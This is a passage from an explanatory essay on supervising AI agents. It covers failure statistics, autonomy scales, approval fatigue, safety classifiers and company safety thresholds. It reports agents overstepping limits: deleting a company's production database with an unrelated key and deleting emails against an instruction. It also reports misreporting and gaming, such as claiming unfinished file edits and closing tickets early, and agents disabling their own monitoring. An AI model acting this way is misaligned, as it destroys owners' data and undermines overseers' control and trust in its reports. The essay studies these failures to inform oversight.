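| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent made a separate model call for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported work on 15 files but had not updated one of them |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted advice on a document and the agent rewrote parts of it |
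| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent closed support tickets before customers had confirmed that their problems were solved |

Autonomy boundary failures are the category closest to exceeding authority. About half were actions outside the scope of the task. The category also includes agents that asked for permission they didn't need, but complaints about agents that took a serious step without asking were more than three times as common. Excluding the needless requests, agents exceeded what they were allowed to do in about 14% of all failures.

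Adherence failures also show the limits of the first premise. Violations of an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of all failures, nearly twice the share for unwanted widening of a task. Giving an agent more instruction does not help much if the agent ignores it. But adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of the reports over the 18 months, which may mean that newer models follow instructions better.

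The shares describe what people post about, which can differ from what happens to them. To check, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, giving each short descriptions of five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it. Bypassing a security control, for example, made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 5 of the 17 people who rated this type had seen it happen. This figure is rough because so few people rated each type.

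The survey participants also expected the most serious failures, including bypassing security controls, to be the hardest to notice. An owner can see a rude reply immediately but might not learn for months that an agent had turned off the fraud check. Part of this link may come from unfamiliarity, though. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only imagined it did, and most ratings of rare failures came from people imagining them.

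### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's main database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when its login details didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. Railway required no confirmation. The volume held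 both the live database and its backups, and the deletion erased them in nine seconds.

When Crane then asked why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, since the model may produce an account that fits the question. But the command is on record, and nobody had asked for a deletion.

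Even if the guess had been right, the agent would have exceeded its authority by deleting something without being asked, using a key meant for another purpose. But the routine task would probably have succeeded, and Crane might never have found out.

The instruction was not unusually open-ended either. The problem arose when the agent hit an obstacle that the instruction didn't cover, because an agent pursuing a goal looks for another route when the usual one fails. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes this pattern, in which an agent keeps a legitimate goal but generates workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. A narrow task therefore offers less protection than the first premise suggests, because it may not stay narrow once the agent meets an obstacle.

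Crane wrote while the company was still in crisis, with only a three-month-old backup. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, had replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway later recovered the data, and Cooper explained that the deletion had gone through an outdated part of Railway's system, which the company has since fixed. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed the recovery.

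### Writing the limits down

The obvious remedy is to state the limits in the instruction. This works very well in short tasks, where *AM-Bench* agents with complete instructions stayed within the limits in more than 99% of the tasks they finished. Changing the instructions is also the remedy people choose most. It made up 36% of the longer-term fixes described by users in the MANDATE survey who had experienced a failure.

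But PocketOS had written limits. One of the rules the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's system instead, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion. Any programmer would still have understood that it ruled out deleting a database. A broader rule, such as "do nothing you can't undo", covers more cases but relies on the model to recognise them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls the exploits that an instruction fails to anticipate "unknown unknowns" and tests whether any wording can prevent them.

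An agent can also stop following a limit during a long task. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but not to act "until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting emails. The software had apparently dropped the rule when it condensed the accumulated text to fit the model's memory. But when Yue asked, the agent replied that it remembered the rule, so it may have had the rule and broken it anyway.

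### Taking away access

When the surrounding software enforces a limit, the limit holds even if the model doesn't read, remember or obey it. If Crane's key had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete anything. Crane asks for keys that work only for particular operations and for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), also advises organisations to isolate agents and to increase their autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

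Restricting an agent's access requires someone to know what each key allows, and Crane didn't. Restrictions may also fail against an agent that is good at getting around them, as the Medicare incident shows. They also prevent useful work, since an agent that can't access the live database can't repair it.

A more basic weakness is that access controls apply to tools, while authority often depends on what the agent uses them for. To show the delivery charge earlier, the agent needs permission to edit the checkout page, which also lets it hide the checkout button. No setting allows one edit and blocks the other. Soto's proposal addresses part of this problem by having a system outside the agent decide whether a new action is permitted when the task changes materially. This would probably have caught the PocketOS agent as it moved from a staging job to deleting storage. Hiding the button is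 harder to catch because it looks like another edit to the page.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, also warns against treating less autonomy as a complete safeguard. It identifies 12 ways the relationship between users and agents fails, and all 12 occurred at both autonomy levels it compares. The level did affect how far the damage spread and whether anyone could undo it, which is still a good reason to restrict access, especially to anything the owner couldn't replace.

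### Training a model to infer the limits

A model could instead learn to work out what the person would refuse. OpenAI moved further in this direction on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

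The Spec limits the model's judgement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A new section of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. An agent that follows it would understand that the owner wants more sales, so it would leave the checkout button visible even without a rule about buttons.

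Only this remedy could cover methods nobody thought of, but it isn't finished. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the Spec solid but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

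The locked postcode file from the earlier example is a hard case. If the lock is there to prevent careless edits to the file, the owner may be pleased that the agent strips the spaces in the customer's browser instead. If it is there because the payment company needs postcodes exactly as customers type them, stripping the spaces anywhere defeats its purpose. The agent can't tell from the lock which reason applies, so it should ask.

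A model can also infer permission where there is none. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. An agent's owner can read written rules and test access restrictions before work begins, but can't inspect what the model will infer in situations that haven't arisen.

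The shop owner therefore needs different safeguards for the different ways an agent might reduce abandoned checkouts. The agent never has to change the fraud check, so the owner can withhold access to it. Owners disagree about discounts, so this owner should write down a rule for them. Few owners would think to forbid an agent from hiding the checkout button, and the agent needs to edit that page, so the owner can rely only on the model's judgement to prevent this. If the model judges badly and hides the button, fewer checkouts will be abandoned, and the owner may mistake the drop for good news.

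## Supervising an agent while it works

A shop owner who has to rely on the model's judgement can still check on the agent. Supervision ranges from approving every action to looking only at the finished work. Checking less often takes less of the owner's time, but the owner also finds mistakes later.

### Five forms of supervision

| What the person does | What they see | What they can catch | When it comes too late |
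|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | One command or edit before it runs | A plainly dangerous action, such as deleting the order history | When earlier steps that looked harmless have already done damage |
| Approves a plan | The intended steps before work starts | A wrong approach, such as discounts the owner dislikes | When the agent departs from the plan |
| Reviews at set points | The work so far and the next important step | A mistake that hasn't yet led to anything costly | When the damage happens between stops |
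| Watches and interrupts | The agent's actions as they happen | An agent that is stuck or working on the wrong thing | When the harmful action takes only seconds |
| Reviews the result | The finished work, perhaps with a record of the steps | Faults that someone can still repair | When the agent has done something irreversible |

Having a person approve each action works poorly when the harm comes from several steps combined. The owner might approve a way to detect hesitant customers, then a second layout for the checkout page, then a line of code that shows those customers the second layout. Each edit looks reasonable, but together they could hide the checkout button from those customers.

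A plan might show how these edits fit together, but it covers only what the agent intends at the start. The PocketOS agent's plan probably wouldn't have included deleting a storage volume, because the agent decided to delete it only when its login details failed.

Planned checkpoints can cover some of these surprises. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, recommends deciding in advance how to supervise money transfers, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. The rule can differ for each. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds reviews that the software triggers during a run, for example when costs rise or the agent behaves unusually.

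A person watching an agent work can respond to problems that nobody listed in advance. Users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, can take over the browser at any time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment in which working with a person improved agents' performance, although communication problems added steps when the users were simulated.

### Scales based on the person's role

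Engineers graded automation by the person's role long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Murky water and slow communication made constant control difficult, so it helped to have an onboard computer handle short stretches of work while a person monitored it. The study's ten-level scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Near the middle, one level has the computer wait for a person's approval before acting, while another lets it act unless the person objects in time, even if that person is asleep.

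*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. At every level, it shows the same agent handling the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level and user's role | How the agent works on the report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user leads the research | Control the whole process |
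| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edit the plan and take over any part |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks which topics to pursue | Pause the agent and request changes, but not necessarily take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or approval | Supply what it needs, approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read its activity logs or switch it off |

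The model and its tools stay the same throughout, which supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Their levels describe how much autonomy an agent is granted, but their proposed test separates autonomy from capability less clearly. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent that rarely consults anyone but often fails could therefore get a lower level than a more competent agent that acts just as freely.

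The scale is already in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, requires stricter controls at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) classifies agents by these levels and separately records which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, and how a user can stop the agent. These details can matter more than the level. For example, two agents might both have an approver, but one asks before every payment and the other treats the first approval as permission for all later payments.

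The term "consultant" can mislead because it may refer to either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale on which the AI is the consultant and helps only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the term for the user, and their agent leads the work.

### Scoring an agent from its code

Testing an agent by running it costs money and may cause harm. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the code that connects the model to its tools and users, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

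| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed in advance | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

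The first two attributes measure the agent's possible impact, and the other three measure oversight. Some are easy to find. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run any code, and seven had the highest autonomy score for human involvement. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on the scores for actions was 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code hard to judge. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because a supervisor most needs to know what the agent can do.

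A single autonomy score would hide important differences. GPT-Academic got the highest autonomy scores for actions, environment and coordination, but the lowest for human involvement because it always consults the user. An average would make it look moderately autonomous, but its safety could depend almost entirely on how carefully the user reads its requests, which the code can't show.

Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Counting approval requests would make the first agent look better supervised, even if every click was trivial.

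### When one person runs many agents

A level of autonomy describes how one agent relates to its user, but a user may have several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. When Claude Code reviews other people's work for him, he goes back to checking each review himself. His role therefore differs between agents, and no single level of autonomy shows how much attention he has left.

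Suppose the shop's agent takes 400 actions and the owner spends 15 seconds approving each one. That takes 100 minutes. With ten such agents, approval takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. If the owner has only 100 minutes for all ten, the owner can spend only 1.5 seconds on each action.

The owner could instead approve a few consequential actions, or only the plan and the result:

| Supervision | One agent | Ten agents |
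|---|---|---|
| Approve 400 actions, at 15 seconds each | 100 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Approve 8 consequential actions, at 2 minutes each | 16 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Spend 5 minutes on the plan and 20 on the result | 25 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The second arrangement gives each important action eight times as much attention and takes less than a sixth of the total time. But a person or program has to pick the right eight actions. The figures also leave out the time the owner needs to remember what each agent was doing.

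### Why less instruction can mean less oversight

The case that agents needing less instruction will receive less oversight has five premises.

1. An agent that needs less instruction can take more actions before it needs a person.
2. People will use this ability to give agents longer tasks and run more of them at once.
3. The time people have for supervision will not grow as fast as the number of actions.
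4. A short instruction gives people less to compare each action with, so judging an action takes more thought.
5. People who stop doing the work lose some of the knowledge they need to judge it.

If all five premises are true, people will examine a smaller share of actions and judge them less well. The experience of OpenAI's researchers, whose agents work for far longer than anyone could watch, is good evidence for the first three. The fourth is true when an owner asks only for fewer abandoned checkouts, though a clear test of success can make up for some of the detail missing from the request.

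Even so, examining fewer actions doesn't have to mean less oversight. An owner who thinks carefully about eight important actions may have more control than one who approves 400 with little thought. Programs can check actions too. The argument is therefore strongest against companies that give agents more freedom without changing how they supervise them. How much oversight these companies lose depends partly on how well people were checking actions before.

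### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's earlier figures showed that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't simply agree to everything.

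A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one permission request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

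An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts make it possible to work out how often the people and the check agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both people and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone, because people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

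The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check the default. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval of each action with this "auto mode" as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier model checks every tool call and labels it safe or risky. If it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if Claude can't make progress.

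Inside Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to a company drive failed. But in tests by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check looks mainly for destructive actions and actions outside the user's own systems, so it would probably let an agent hide the shop's checkout button.

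### How supervisors lose their skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered factories and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

Skills fade without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may operate it poorly when it fails. Yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what has been happening, and someone who has to take over suddenly has little time to find out. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

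Monitoring is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. And if a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable overall.

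Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They hold that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that how companies design agents makes this worse. An agent's user has to approve actions, follow a fast stream of information and anticipate harm while pursuing their own goal. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view. As they delegate more work, they also get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge it.

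Studies from several fields have found weaker critical thinking, poorer vigilance and a loss of skill among people who use automation or AI. Early research also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

The evidence that people supervise poorly is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents makes them worse over time. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent for a year, and reduced brain connectivity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. In Anthropic's experiment, attention fell within a session, but tiredness may have caused that. A stronger test would follow supervisors for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

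People may also fail to notice their own lapses, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people. A second study recorded the gaze and physiological signals of 36 programmers while they worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or subtly wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor supervision could also affect how models behave. If a company trains a model on users' approvals, approvals from tired people may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

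Suggested remedies include having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take breaks, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Companies could also keep the person who reviews the work separate from anyone who benefits from its approval, though this would be hard in a shop with one owner.

They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the operator would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this problem by revealing each planted error to the supervisor immediately afterwards. It would still have to decide what to do with the supervisor's scores, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these could easily become workplace surveillance.

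One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they are expected to authorise. That difference doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, perhaps because they have learned what to check.

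### Is it enough to be able to intervene?

Another answer to the attention problem is that people don't need to approve every step as long as they can intervene when it matters. Anthropic interpreted experienced users' interruptions this way. Similarly, a shop owner doesn't approve every sentence an employee writes to a customer.

Supervision works only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it, stops the agent in time and can put things right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives some idea of how often these conditions hold, based on interviews with 17 developers with experience of coding agents.

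The developers rarely watched agents work. Some noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. They could stop an agent partway through, but correcting it was often unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

Most supervision happened before or after the run. Developers set limits, drafted plans with the agent and divided work into small pieces that they could test. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts:

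- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size, because the agent had written the code. Both are examples of the loss of understanding that Bainbridge described, though they involve code the developers had never known well rather than skills they had lost.

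The shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. If the tests are good, reading the test results may catch more errors than reading thousands of lines of code. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can review.

The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. Most of the tasks were small, which made live monitoring less important. People may watch more closely when an agent works for hours on something valuable. The study is therefore better evidence that intervention can fail than of how often it fails now.

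Being able to intervene is probably enough when mistakes develop slowly and people can reverse them. If an agent spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong page, the owner can stop it and restore the old version. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone watching to stop it. Such actions need a block or an approval beforehand. Owners also can't intervene when they don't notice a change, such as a disabled fraud check.

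### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think that a person should always keep some control, however good the agent is. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish five levels by what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest, it creates and runs new code.

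They reason as follows:

1. The more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to safety, security and privacy, because errors can accumulate and the agent can act outside limits that people anticipated.
2. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.
3. Agents that leave people some control can provide many of the same benefits with less risk.

One cautionary example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

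The main difficulty is defining full autonomy. If writing and running new code is enough, ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous, including those that Carlini kept on isolated machines. But *Defining AI Agents* states that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. This condition excludes many coding agents, which makes the conclusion easier to accept but the recommendation much narrower.

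The second premise is also open to dispute. Feng and colleagues suggest that running an agent without human involvement might be justified in a closed environment, or where the information is so complicated that people would introduce errors. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support, since adding human approval to the automated check stopped hardly any additional dangerous commands. However, the experiment tested only one narrow kind of judgement, and people had designed the check and could turn it off.

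Mitchell and colleagues argue that people could keep some control over AI while still seeking the benefits that full autonomy might bring, such as solving global problems or correcting human mistakes. This is persuasive when control would reduce those benefits only slightly. But if an agent has to respond to a cyberattack in less than a second, waiting for a person could remove the benefit, although people could still set the agent's limits beforehand and shut it down later.

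The missile example supports comparing separate sources of information, as well as keeping humans in control. The people involved found the error by comparing separate systems, and someone who had seen only the faulty display might have believed it. A supervisor who knows only what the agent reports might likewise believe a false report.

### When light supervision is defensible

Light supervision is easiest to justify when people can reverse the agent's actions, check its results, restrict its access and read a record of what it did. Each condition makes up for attention that the supervisor can't give.

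Reversible actions give the owner time to notice a mistake. An agent can redesign a page if the old version is easy to restore, but it should get approval before emailing 10,000 customers. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that people can shut down easily and cheaply from those that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight. Many agents' tasks are of the first kind, which is a good reason to stop them automatically when something looks wrong.

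If the results can be checked, the owner can judge the agent's work without following every step. The owner should track completed sales as well as abandoned checkouts, and place a few trial orders as a hesitant customer would.

Restricting the agent's access reduces the number of actions the owner has to supervise. If the agent can't send emails or change the fraud check, the owner doesn't have to watch for either. More of the agent's actions can also be reversed if it works on a copy of the shop.

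Records help only if someone can read them. Cihon and colleagues found it hard to distinguish logs that help developers from information that helps users. A useful record for the shop owner might show each page before and after a change, with the reason for the change. It should come from the harness's log of actions rather than the agent's summary. Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

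The conditions also depend on each other. A change that the owner could reverse in a second can still cost months of sales if no check or record reveals it. An agent rewriting product descriptions on a copy of the shop could meet all four conditions, so the owner could reasonably leave it alone for an afternoon. An agent changing the live checkout would meet fewer, because restoring the old page doesn't bring back customers who have already left. The owner could still let that agent work freely on a copy and approve each change before it goes live.

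## Company thresholds and legal duties

A shop owner can decide case by case how closely to supervise an agent, but governments and the companies that train AI models need rules for when stronger safeguards become necessary. Several of the companies' rules depend on how much AI research a model can do or speed up, because a model that improves AI could bring both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner.

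### From intern to researcher

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The person directing an intern supplies the goal and usually the test of success, while the person supervising a researcher would presumably have to judge goals and tests that the system chose.

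As evidence, OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Fewer researchers were coming to sessions where other teams helped them fix experiments, and one team had stopped holding these sessions. Agents' success rates had also generally risen since January.

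Most of this shows that researchers use agents heavily, but not that the agents do good work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition also includes no success rate, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had missed the goal.

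METR's November finding that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week is better support for OpenAI's claim. The claim is probably true as worded, but the wording is modest, because "under human direction" allows for people stepping in, as they had to during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. There is much less evidence of progress towards the automated researcher. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people chose the research priorities.

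### What the thresholds measure

Reaching the intern goal doesn't by itself trigger any safeguard. The companies set their triggers in separate safety policies. The table covers the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July 2026.

| Threshold | How the company measures it | What follows |
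|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High": the model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Automated tests, closer study by experts and a judgement by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical": AI research is fully automated, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
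| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Task-based tests, trends in benchmark scores and staff surveys | An assessment of the danger in its risk reports, but no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: AI has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its earlier rate | Regular tests meant to give early warning | Stronger security and a review of the safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
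| Google DeepMind, automation: AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | The same | The same review, with stricter security |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that automatic commitment.

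Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and it clarified the definition in April. The difference is important because if researchers write code twice as fast but then have to wait for a free computer, progress may hardly speed up.

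None of these thresholds measures how much instruction a model needs. OpenAI's "Critical" level and Google DeepMind's automation level come closest, because they describe AI doing the work of whole research teams. A company could cross Anthropic's threshold while people still chose every experiment, as long as the experiments went fast enough.

OpenAI has acted on a different threshold, one for cyberattacks. On August 7, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing fell by only about 2%. The restriction may have contained the most dangerous model, but researchers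 used the spare computers for other work. A threshold meant to slow AI research as a whole would have to cover those other models too.

### METR's check on Anthropic

A company that measures its own models also decides when its rules apply. Anthropic let METR check its measurements, and METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment, which METR published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

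METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

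METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. On METR's central estimates, then, whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only AI's part. The baseline matters too, since version 3.0 used 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later period.

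The assessment also confirms that research can speed up without AI being fully autonomous. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's research seems to have roughly doubled in pace while people still directed the most important work.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to share its main conclusions. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

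Even so, the public learned things that Anthropic's own reports had left out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the overall factor plausibly did exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

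Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The day before the announcement, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model probably did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus for investors, which explains that the decision was based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

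Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Both steps were voluntary, so Anthropic can reverse them.

### Safety cases and a 35-second halt

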